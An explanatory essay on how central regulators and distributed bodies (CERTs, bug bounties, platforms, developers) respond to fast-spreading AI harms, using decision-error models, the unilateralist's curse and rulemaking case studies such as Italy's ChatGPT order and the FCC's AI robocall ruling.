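# Centralized and distributed institutions for responding to fast-moving AI harms

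## Fast-moving AI harms and the institutions that answer them

A fast-moving AI harm is one that an AI system causes or makes easier and that spreads widely before a new rule can be made. Rulemaking, the process by which an agency or legislature adopts a binding general rule, usually takes years. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 percent of them most likely showed women in a sexualised way. Attacks on newly found software flaws can start even sooner. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report from the security firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average start using a flaw a week before its maker releases a repair. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's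 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The measure covers software attacks in general and includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it does not describe the typical flaw. A fault in one widely used AI model could also reach every product that depends on it at once, a risk that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a single point of failure.

Several institutions can respond to a fast-moving harm before a new rule is made. A central regulator, a single public body with authority over everyone in its field and territory, may be able to use its existing powers to issue a binding emergency order before it finishes a full investigation. When a harm crosses borders, several national regulators may act on it at once, and in the United States individual states may act too. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive, check and pass on reports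 of security flaws and attacks. Companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. Online platforms take content down after a notice and compare uploads with hash lists, which are shared digital fingerprints that let many platforms recognise the same image or video. Some also consult safety councils, which are panels of outside advisers. AI developers can change or switch off a model that runs on their own servers.

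### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law call the gap between technical change and rulemaking the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it as the point where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites a 2011 chapter by Marchant for the term. David Collingridge had already argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot predict a technology's social effects while it is young, and that by the time they see the effects the technology is hard to change. Adam Thierer, a critic of early regulation, treats this "Collingridge dilemma" as the pacing problem combined with a remedy, early regulation, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge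 Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), published on the libertarian blog Technology Liberation Front. In a companion piece on the same blog (2018), he gives three causes for the lag: digital inventions build on one another and so multiply, the public quickly comes to expect them, and American government has lost much of its ability to adapt.

Some rules use how much computing power was used to train a model to decide which developers must manage risks more strictly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers then found they could improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, recalls that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided European Union officials who had worked on AI for years. The EU's AI Act entered into force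 in 2024, and Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, says that, after a 2026 amendment, the first of its main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against trying to make the law catch up with technology. General law on civil wrongs, contracts and crime, Dickinson argues, already covers most of what new technology does, since fraud committed with a new tool is still fraud. On this view, rules written for one technology lock in its early designs, favour the large firms that help to draft them, and prove too laborious for agencies to update. One expert in the survey behind *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) agreed that regulation lags innovation but called this "an old argument and not universally true".

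Dickinson's argument is stronger on whether the law forbids a harm than on whether anyone can stop it within days. Lawsuits ordinarily begin after the damage and move slowly, although judges can issue urgent injunctions. Hadfield and Clark raise a different problem, that even a prompt legislature may lack the technical means to turn a legal requirement into a working control on an AI system. Speed and technical capacity therefore need separate attention, since a regulator with emergency powers but no engineers might quickly take the wrong action.

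### Central and distributed as matters of degree

In a distributed arrangement, which political scientists also call polycentric, several bodies can each act on the same problem without a common superior. Schiff treats centralisation as a spectrum. A central authority can spread its costs over many cases and coordinate more easily, while separate bodies can adapt to local needs and are less vulnerable to a single failure or to capture by the industry they oversee. It is often unclear which advantages matter more in a given field.

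When a harm spreads in days, the information about it, the authority to decide on a response and the power to compel others often lie with different parties. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Most international institutions cannot enforce anything against states or firms. A government may thus have the power to stop a harm that only a company can see.

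| Institution | Who holds the information | Who may decide | Who can compel others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central regulator | Mostly the companies it oversees | The regulator | The regulator, across its field and territory |
| Several national regulators | Companies, plus each regulator's own files | Each regulator separately | Each regulator, inside its own borders |
| US states | Companies, plus residents who complain | Each state's legislature, attorney general and courts | Each state, unless federal law displaces its rules |
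| CERT | The CERT, the finder and the product's maker | The maker, on the repair; the CERT, on its own warnings | Usually nobody |
| Bug bounty | The finder, then the company | The company | Nobody outside the company |
| Platform takedown | The platform and the sender of the notice | Each platform | The platform over its users; in some places a court or regulator over the platform |
| Shared hash list | The members together | Usually each member for its own service | Usually nobody |
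| Safety council | The platform, which chooses what to share | The platform | Usually nobody |
| AI developer | The developer | The developer | The developer over users of its servers, but not over people who run a downloaded copy |

The last row shows why the same company can be central to stopping one harm and nearly powerless over another. A developer's servers are a chokepoint, a place where one actor can stop a harm for everyone, but the developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

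### Where the idea of polycentric governance comes from

In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom traced the term to essays by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, collected in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi contrasted two ways of organising a social task. In a directed order, a superior instructs subordinates. In a polycentric order, many independent units adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

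Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities. They argued that the many overlapping towns, districts and agencies of a metropolitan area, though formally independent, might work as a system if they competed, made contracts with each other and had some way to settle disputes. Whether they worked as a system in a given place had to be determined by observation. Reformers of the time saw the overlap as chaos and wanted to merge these governments into one, which the article called "Gargantua".

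In 1972, Vincent Ostrom restated the conditions under which a patchwork of governments is efficient. Each unit must match the scale of the problem it handles, the units must be able to cooperate where all of them gain, and somebody must be able to resolve their conflicts. He conceded that the 1961 article had neglected Polanyi's point about a shared system of rules. He also held that a mainly central system can contain polycentric parts, and the reverse. Ostrom's conditions are hard to meet for AI harms. For example, a fake image can cross twenty borders in an afternoon, so no single country matches the scale of the problem.

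Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, tested the idea over several decades and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Elinor Ostrom, 2010), describes the early work on water in California. Public and private water producers there shared underground basins, and on the coast they pumped out so much that seawater seeped in. The researchers found that many separate agencies had worked out productive arrangements at several scales without a single authority over them.

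Police studies from the 1970s offer a closer comparison. Researchers in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis compared large city departments with smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, and others did the same in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which the large department did better across the range of indicators. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments seldom duplicated each other's services to the same residents, and areas with many patrol departments were more efficient. Radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient where a few producers served everyone, so the best arrangement combined many patrol departments with a few providers of these shared services.

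Ostrom's findings also lent support to community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that later research suggests the practice was generally ineffective once governments adopted it widely, and attributes the failures to the way federal, state and local agencies manoeuvred around each other. This does not undermine the comparison of large and small departments, but it is a reason to doubt that a local success can be repeated on a national scale.

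The findings on police and water apply less directly to AI. Burglaries are local and groundwater basins drain over years, whereas AI harms can spread quickly from place to place. Ostrom attributes good local services partly to dissatisfied residents' ability to move to another town, but moving does not help the victim of a fake image. The ability to move may even harm the public, because AI firms can relocate to escape stricter rules. The finding on laboratories and radios applies best to AI, and it suggests looking at each task in a response separately before deciding how many bodies should perform it.

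### The six steps of a response

Any response to a harm, such as a fake intimate image, has six steps, whoever runs it. First, the image must be detected, perhaps by the woman it depicts, a friend or an automated filter. It must then be reported to a body that can act, and that body must judge whether the image is fake and whether it breaks the law or the platform's rules. If it does, someone acts, for instance by deleting the image or closing the account that posted it. The action then has to reach everyone concerned, including other platforms that may host copies. Finally, mistakes must be corrected, as when a reviewer restores a lawful picture that a moderator removed.

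The same steps apply to a software flaw. A researcher finds it and reports it to the maker, engineers confirm it and write a patch, and thousands of customers install the patch, which may be faulty and need replacing. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and the public after a set time, to give the maker time to write a patch before the flaw is widely known.

When the steps follow one another, the time for the whole response is the sum of their times:

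T = t(detect) + t(report) + t(judge) + t(act) + t(spread)

The total response time excludes correction, which repairs errors and does not stop the harm. Suppose that nobody notices a harm for three weeks, a moderator takes an hour to judge it, and removing copies takes another week. Halving the moderator's time would save thirty minutes out of about four weeks. Institutions also specialise in different steps. A bug bounty mainly pays for detection and reporting, a hash list mainly speeds up the spread of a decision, and an emergency order is a way of acting. Comparing their speeds makes little sense unless the measurements cover the same steps.

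### Measuring speed and error

Two measures of speed recur in the evidence. Time to first action runs from the start of the harm to the first step that changes what someone can do, such as a deletion, a disabled feature or a binding order. Time to containment runs from the same start until the harm stops spreading. Organisations often measure from the first report instead, which leaves out any delay in detecting the harm.

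Liu's paper on governance lag concerns robots and jobs, but its way of measuring delay is useful here. Liu separately times how long an effect takes to become visible, how long institutions take to respond once they have verified it, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as responses. Liu adds that an institution may respond quickly to the cases it sees but miss most cases, so response times need to be reported with the share of cases the institution sees.

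Published figures often measure the time to the first reaction, which is easier to date than the end of a harm's spread. After the wave of Grok images, X said that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that other users could still undress people in photographs. Measuring the response time only up to X's announcement would therefore have wrongly treated the harm as contained.

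A false alarm is action against something harmless or lawful, and a miss is a real harm that nobody acted on. False alarms can outnumber correct actions even when the error rate looks small. Suppose a filter checks a million images, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it removes 950 harmful images and 9,990 harmless ones. Its operator could truthfully advertise a 1 percent false alarm rate, although 91 percent of its removals were mistakes. So it matters whether a published false alarm rate is a share of all harmless items or of all actions.

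Missed cases are harder to count because nobody dealt with them. One way to count them is to inspect a random sample, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did when it examined 20,000 of Grok's images to estimate how many of 4.6 million were sexualised. Most institutions publish nothing comparable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to assess how well current AI risk management works.

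Nobody has compared how a centralized and a distributed system respond to the same AI harm. Real cases differ in how fast the harm spread, how much press attention it drew and what the law already allowed, so the number of authorities may explain little of why one country responded quickly and another slowly. Elinor Ostrom's studies of matched neighbourhoods come closest to the comparison needed, but no similar study exists for AI.

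Cybersecurity and content removal have the longest records of response speed and error, but these records apply unevenly to AI. A software patch fixes a flaw on every machine whose owner installs it, but a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. Platforms can use digital fingerprints to recognise pictures they have seen before, whereas an image generator can produce a new picture each time.

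## How the number of decision-makers changes speed and error

The number of people or agencies that must agree before anyone acts affects how quickly they respond and which mistakes they make. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) modelled the effect on mistakes in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares ways of organizing an economy by how they accept or reject investment projects. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in their polyarchy any one unit can approve a project, even one that another unit has turned down.

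Deciding whether to act on a reported AI harm has the same form as deciding whether to accept a project. Accepting a bad project corresponds to a false alarm, and rejecting a good one corresponds to a miss. Unlike in everyday speech, "hierarchy" here means that every decider must approve an action. Twenty countries that act only by unanimous vote therefore form a hierarchy, although none commands the others, whereas a regulator that lets one official issue an emergency order has a single decider. A central body can be quick or slow, depending on how many people must approve its actions.

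### Error rates under each rule

Let a be the chance that a decider acts on something harmless, b the chance that a decider misses a real harm, and n the number of deciders. Suppose for now that all deciders are equally good, make mistakes independently, and tell one another only "yes" or "no".

If any one may act, the group leaves a harmless item alone only when all n deciders judge it correctly, which has probability (1 − a)^n. The group misses a real harm only when every decider misses it. So:

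False alarms = 1 − (1 − a)^n

Misses = b^n

If all must agree, a false alarm requires every decider to make the same mistake, and a single doubter is enough to cause a miss:

False alarms = a^n

Misses = 1 − (1 − b)^n

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees that act when at least k of their n members agree. If a committee of three decides by majority, the chance that it acts is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the chance that one member votes to act. For a harmless item, p = a, and for a real harm, p = 1 − b.

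Suppose each decision-maker has a 10 percent false alarm rate and a 30 percent miss rate. The table applies each rule to 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Real harms acted on, of 50 | Harmless items acted on, of 950 | Share of actions that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 10% | 30% | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| Any one of three may act | 27.1% | 2.7% | 49 | 257 | 84% |
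| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 21.6% | 39 | 27 | 40% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 65.7% | 17 | 1 | 5% |

Compared with a single decider, letting any of three bodies act cuts missed harms from 15 to about one but adds 162 mistaken actions. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates mistaken actions but leaves 33 of the 50 real harms unaddressed. Majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single decider, but it requires three evaluations for every alert. Under majority rule, 40 percent of actions are still mistaken, because harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 19 to one.

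*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the model, covering more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more of their managers to agree bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and passed over more good ones, as the model predicts. The effect appeared even though stock prices are close to random. Fund managers are not responding to a spreading harm, though, and the study supports the direction of the effect more than any particular error rate.

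### Choosing a rule by the cost of each mistake

No voting rule is best in general, because a miss and a false alarm may do very different amounts of damage. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recommends that a committee require the smallest number of votes at which acting does more good than harm on average.

In the example, an alert that gets one vote out of three has only a 4 percent chance of being real. With two votes the chance is 46 percent, and with three it is 95 percent. One vote should be enough if a miss does more than about 24 times as much damage as a false alarm. If a miss does between 1.2 and 24 times as much damage, the majority rule is best, and below that, waiting for all three is best. Hiding a suspected fake nude for a day while a moderator checks it could easily meet the 24-to-one test, but switching off a model that hospitals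 depend on might not.

The same reasoning determines whether to require one approval or two. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz consider projects on which two reviewers disagree. If accepting these projects is beneficial on average, it is better to require only one approval, an arrangement they call polyarchy. If it is not, it is better to require a second approval.

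They also show that mixed structures can reduce both errors at once. Suppose six bodies work in three pairs, and any pair may act if both its members agree. With the error rates above, the false alarm rate is 3.0 percent and the miss rate is 13.3 percent. A committee of all six that acts on any three votes lowers these rates to 1.6 and 7.0 percent, but all six must be able to count one another's votes, while the pairs need no contact with each other. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough layers of this kind would give perfect decisions, and that only the cost of so many evaluations prevents this.

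### What waiting costs

Suppose three hypothetical bodies work independently and each takes 12 days on average to act. Suppose also that their times follow an exponential distribution, so a body that has already waited a week is no closer to acting than one that has just started. If all three start together, the first acts after an average of 12/3 = 4 days, because three bodies working at once finish at three times the rate of one. On average, the second acts 12/2 = 6 days later and the third acts 12 days after that, for a total of 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 days. If each body starts only when the one before has finished, the average total is 36 days.

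Now suppose that a harm doubles every four days and begins with 1,000 copies of an image.

| When the response takes effect | Fixed delay | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| When the first of three acts | 4 days | 2,000 |
| When the second of three acts | 10 days | 5,700 |
| When a single body acts | 12 days | 8,000 |
| When the last of three acts | 22 days | 45,000 |
| When three have acted in sequence | 36 days | 512,000 |

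From the first row to the fourth, the delay grows fivefold and the harm more than twentyfold. The table's harm figures are also too low because they treat average delays as certain. When delays vary, the occasional long wait adds far more harm than a short wait prevents. If three bodies act at random times and the first to act determines the delay, the average number of copies is about 3,300 instead of 2,000. With a single body, the formula gives an infinite average, although a real harm would eventually run out of people to reach.

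Errors also slow the response. The four-day figure assumes that all three bodies would eventually act on a real harm. If each body misses 30 percent of real harms, none of them acts in 2.7 percent of cases, and in the rest the first action comes after about 6.5 days on average.

Sah and Stiglitz rank the structures differently in their 1988 paper. If every evaluation in a sequence adds the same delay, a committee is fastest because its members evaluate at the same time, followed by a polyarchy and then a hierarchy. Their polyarchy is slower than a committee because its units look at a project one after another, whereas several authorities can start responding to a spreading harm at once. Committees also lose time to discussion. If each of ten members needs a day to present findings, the presentations take ten days when everyone listens together and ninety days when members brief one another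 individually. Sah adds that coordination delays probably do more damage the faster circumstances change.

### Best shot and weakest link

These calculations assume that one body's action is enough to stop the harm, or at least to start a response for everyone, which in many cases is not true. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. Under best shot, the result depends on the greatest effort anyone makes, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers come over the lowest point of a city's only wall. In Varian's third case, total effort, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

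Finding a software flaw is a best-shot task, meaning only one researcher has to succeed, so adding researchers helps. If ten researchers each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. Removing every copy of an image is a weakest-link task. Each added platform makes the image harder to contain, since it stays available if even one platform leaves it up. If ten platforms each have an independent 90 percent chance of removing it within a day, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent.

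A weakest-link task has another drawback when each body decides for itself. If three platforms have the error rates used above, the chance that at least one leaves a fake online is 65.7 percent, the same as under the rule that all must agree. The chance that at least one wrongly removes a lawful picture is 27.1 percent, the same as under the rule that any one may act. Separate decisions therefore produce the worse rate for both kinds of error. Each mistake does less harm, however, because a picture wrongly removed from one site may survive on another, and a fake left on an obscure site reaches fewer people than one on a large site.

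The same incident can contain both kinds of task. If an image generator runs only on its developer's servers, new images can be stopped there, which makes stopping them a best-shot task. Images that users have already saved and posted still have to be removed site by site. Asking whether having many actors is good or bad for an incident as a whole is therefore misleading.

### The unilateralist's curse

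In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Every member wants what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the step's value. A harmful step is taken whenever at least one member overestimates its value enough to take it. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one member makes the mistake and N is the number of members. This is the same as the false alarm formula for a polyarchy.

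In one example, any member of a group can take a step whose harm equals one standard deviation of the members' estimation errors. A single member would wrongly take it about 16 percent of the time, but with four members the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. The bias comes from letting the highest estimate of the step's value decide, since no member is selfish and the individual estimates lean neither way.

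Anyone who finds an unrepaired software flaw can publish its details. Some finders may think a public warning will help users protect themselves, and others that it will mainly help attackers, but once one finder publishes, the caution of the rest has no effect. Wrongly hiding a lawful photograph is less serious, because a moderator can restore it. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder for steps that people can undo, though they note that undoing them takes resources and that opponents may end up reversing one another's actions. A rule that lets any one decision-maker act alone therefore suits temporary measures better than permanent ones.

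"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes several remedies for groups in which any member can act alone. Members can share their evidence or hold a majority vote, which does nearly as well in the paper's simulations as perfect knowledge. Members who cannot communicate can each raise their own standard for acting as the number of possible actors grows. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only when the step's estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and a member of a group of four only when it exceeds 1. Members can also defer to the law, but this works poorly across borders, since the country that takes the most favourable view of the step will allow it. Where every member holds a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do, the most pessimistic member decides instead, and good steps fail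 too often.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Neither side has counted cases, so the historical record does not settle how often lone action helps. The arithmetic of the curse holds either way, and the dispute is over whether institutions already discourage lone action so strongly that encouraging it is useful.

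### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

The model's assumption that deciders judge independently is the least likely to hold. Three regulators who read the same news story, or three platforms that license the same detection software, will often be wrong about the same items. Suppose that the three deciders rely on the same evidence and reach the same judgment in half of all cases, and judge independently in the other half. If any one of them may act, the false alarm rate is then about 19 percent instead of 27, and the miss rate is about 16 percent instead of 3. If all must agree, the false alarm rate is about 5 percent instead of 0.1, and the miss rate is about 48 percent instead of 66. Both rules move closer to a single decider's rates of 10 percent false alarms and 30 percent misses. The choice between central and distributed decisions therefore matters less, and extra deciders give less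 protection than they appear to.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth when its members share a bias:

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges whose scores the panel averages, and ρ is the correlation between their biases, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Their random errors still cancel out, so the panel's score is steadier than one judge's but almost as biased.

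Adding more AI judges may reduce errors only slightly, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Asking one model the same question several times gave nearly identical errors, and a majority of three such answers was barely better than one. Among open-weight models from different families, the average correlation of the underlying judgments was about 0.6. At that correlation, if each model errs 20 percent of the time, Li and Hai's formula gives a majority vote an error rate of about 14 percent even with a very large number of models. A country or platform that adds a second AI filter should therefore not assume that its errors will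 be independent of the first filter's.

Li and Hai also compared voting rules on held-out test items. Setting the number of required votes according to the cost of each mistake cut the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale, even when the calculation wrongly assumed that deciders' errors were independent. Allowing for shared errors cut it to 50.8, so about four-fifths of the total gain came from choosing the rule by cost. They also find that unanimous approval can be weak evidence when deciders tend to be fooled together, as they might be by one convincing hoax.

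Shared evidence also weakens the case for following whoever acts first. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models deciders who gather evidence piece by piece, do not communicate, and act when they are sure enough. When all the evidence is private, the first to decide is as accurate as anyone else. When some of it is common to all, the first decider is less accurate than a person deciding alone, and early deciders can be up to 20 percent less accurate than late ones. The effect is greatest when about half the evidence is common. The others' indecision suggests that their private evidence points the other way, but the first decider does not know this. A majority vote among the early deciders recovers only a little of the lost accuracy. The model is abstract, and real agencies differ in skill and staffing, but it gives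 a second regulator a reason to examine a case independently instead of copying the first.

Relying on the same evidence also reduces the gain in speed. If each body's 12 days consist of eight days waiting for the same records from a developer and an average of four days of its own work, the first of three bodies acts after about 9.3 days instead of four.

### Bodies that wait for one another

The model also assumes that each body tries as hard in a group as it would alone. In Varian's analysis of best-shot tasks, only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes any effort, and the rest free ride. In weakest-link tasks, nobody can rely on the others, so each matches the effort of the least willing party. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found experimental support for this, with free riding greatest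 in best-shot tasks and least in weakest-link tasks. Regulators, unlike participants in an experiment, face publicity and legal duties, either of which could make waiting less attractive.

Waiting for others to act therefore does the most damage where having many actors should help most. Three bodies that can each act alone are no less likely than a single body to miss a harm if expecting the others to step in raises each body's miss rate from 30 to 67 percent, since 0.67 cubed is about 0.30. They are no faster than a single body if each body's average delay rises from 12 to 36 days.

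For total-effort cases, which he treats as equivalent to best-shot cases, Varian recommends putting the whole penalty for failure on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. For an image generator running on a company's own servers, that party would usually be the company. For weakest-link cases, he recommends holding every party to a standard of care and making those who fall below it liable.

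### A hub that pools the evidence

Sah and Stiglitz assume that deciders pass on only a verdict, because sharing everything they know would be impractical. This assumption need not hold for a hub, a single body that receives the underlying evidence from all the others. If each of the three deciders in the example starts from a numerical score with normally distributed error and votes to act when the score is high enough, a hub that averages the scores can keep the false alarm rate at 2.8 percent, the same as a majority vote, while cutting the miss rate from 21.6 to about 11 percent. The average misses fewer cases because the scores distinguish near-certain cases from borderline ones, which votes do not.

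The gain depends on the scores arriving in time. In the timing example, a hub that waits for all three bodies takes 22 days on average, although it could act sooner on a strong partial score. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all three bodies share. Sah points out that people garble facts and nuances when they pass them on, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the evidence itself may be dangerous to circulate, for example if it details an unrepaired flaw.

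When a hub also makes the decisions, the results depend more on how good that one body is. Sah compares the choice between one decision-maker and many to dividing a fortune among investment managers. One manager and ten managers of the same average skill earn the same on average, but one manager's results vary more. A capable hub can serve everyone well, but the mistakes of a hub with poor staff or a hesitant director affect everyone at once.

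## Central regulators: rulemaking and emergency orders

A central regulator makes new rules slowly, which gives outsiders time to find mistakes before a rule binds anyone. An order under its existing powers can take effect within days, sometimes before anyone outside the agency has seen the evidence for it.

### Making a rule

Some of the most detailed measurements of American rulemaking come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO traced the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010.

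OSHA usually begins work on a standard after learning of a hazard from a petition, an inspection or research. It announces that it is considering a standard, and its staff meet employers and unions. For each industry affected, OSHA must show that the required controls are technically possible and that firms can afford them. Staff generally need the employer's permission to visit a workplace for this purpose. Designing a survey of industry practice and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses, where the law requires one, adds about eight months. The White House budget office reviews the draft before OSHA publishes it as a proposal. The public then comments, and witnesses may face cross-examination at a hearing. OSHA revises the text, sends it back to the White House and publishes the final standard, which opponents have 60 days to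 challenge in court.

OSHA took 93 months on average (almost eight years) to complete the whole process, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. It published the proposal 39 months before the end, so it typically worked for about four and a half years before the public saw a draft. Nine standards with timetables set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, although Congress had excused at least three of them from some of the usual steps.

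OSHA sometimes lost a rule because it had rushed. Its fastest standard, finished in 15 months, set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, and a court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, to a standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries. OSHA finished the standard within a year of proposing it, while work on other standards stalled, but Congress then cancelled it.

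OSHA is slower than most agencies, partly because it covers nearly every industry and faces a stricter test in court. The campaign group Public Citizen measured how long economically significant rules took across the federal government, starting from each rule's first appearance on the official agenda. The average was about two and a half years, and almost four for the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The rules that agencies finished in 2016 took 3.8 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

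The European Union's AI Act took longer than the average American rule. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved the first of them to December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the proposal and more than three years after the Act entered into force.

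### Rules that skip the usual steps

American agencies may publish a rule without proposing it first if they find "good cause", for example because delay would endanger the public. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 128 had no prior proposal. Agencies issued between two and ten of these a year in normal times, but 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. They therefore use this exception mostly in emergencies on the scale of a pandemic.

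An interim rule takes effect before the agency collects public comments, and in theory a considered final version later replaces it. This shortcut reduces the analysis behind a rule. A third of the interim rules that responded to COVID-19 included estimates of costs and benefits, compared with 93 percent of interim rules from before the pandemic. GAO found no final version for 64 of the 116 interim rules.

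OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard that binds employers on publication if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them, but it must then complete a permanent standard within six months. Between 1971 and 1983 OSHA used this power nine times, and courts suspended or struck down five of the standards at least in part. In 1983 it estimated that six months of a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain to establish a grave danger, and OSHA issued no further emergency standard for decades. During the pandemic it issued an emergency requirement that large employers have their staff vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the requirement in January 2022, about two months after publication.

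The mine safety agency had a nearly identical power and a better record. It issued five emergency standards after 1987, and by 2012 nobody had challenged any of them in court. It oversees a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a more lenient legal test. This suggests that an emergency power works better for a regulator that already knows its field well, as few AI regulators do.

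OSHA can also penalise employers for breaching a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, even where it has no standard on the hazard. Its officials told GAO that this duty is hard to enforce against emerging hazards because they must prove that the industry recognised the hazard. A broad duty in AI law could likewise be hardest to enforce when a harm is new.

### Three orders under existing powers

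On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows national authorities to temporarily limit processing. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule that required the full board to ratify it within 30 days.

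OpenAI blocked users in Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data for training, and an age check. Service resumed on 28 April. OpenAI had repaired the original fault before the order, so the order did not contain the leak, but it led the company to change how it treated personal data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while use of tools for evading blocks increased.

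The Garante's full investigation achieved less in three years than the emergency order did in four weeks. The investigation ended in a fine of 15 million euros in November 2024, which a court in Rome suspended in March 2025 and annulled a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine had been the only final GDPR decision on generative AI in Europe. The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains.

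The American case began on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, published a ruling that took effect immediately. A 1991 law already required callers to get consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the five commissioners unanimously declared that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. The FCC had a head start because it had opened an inquiry into AI calls the previous November.

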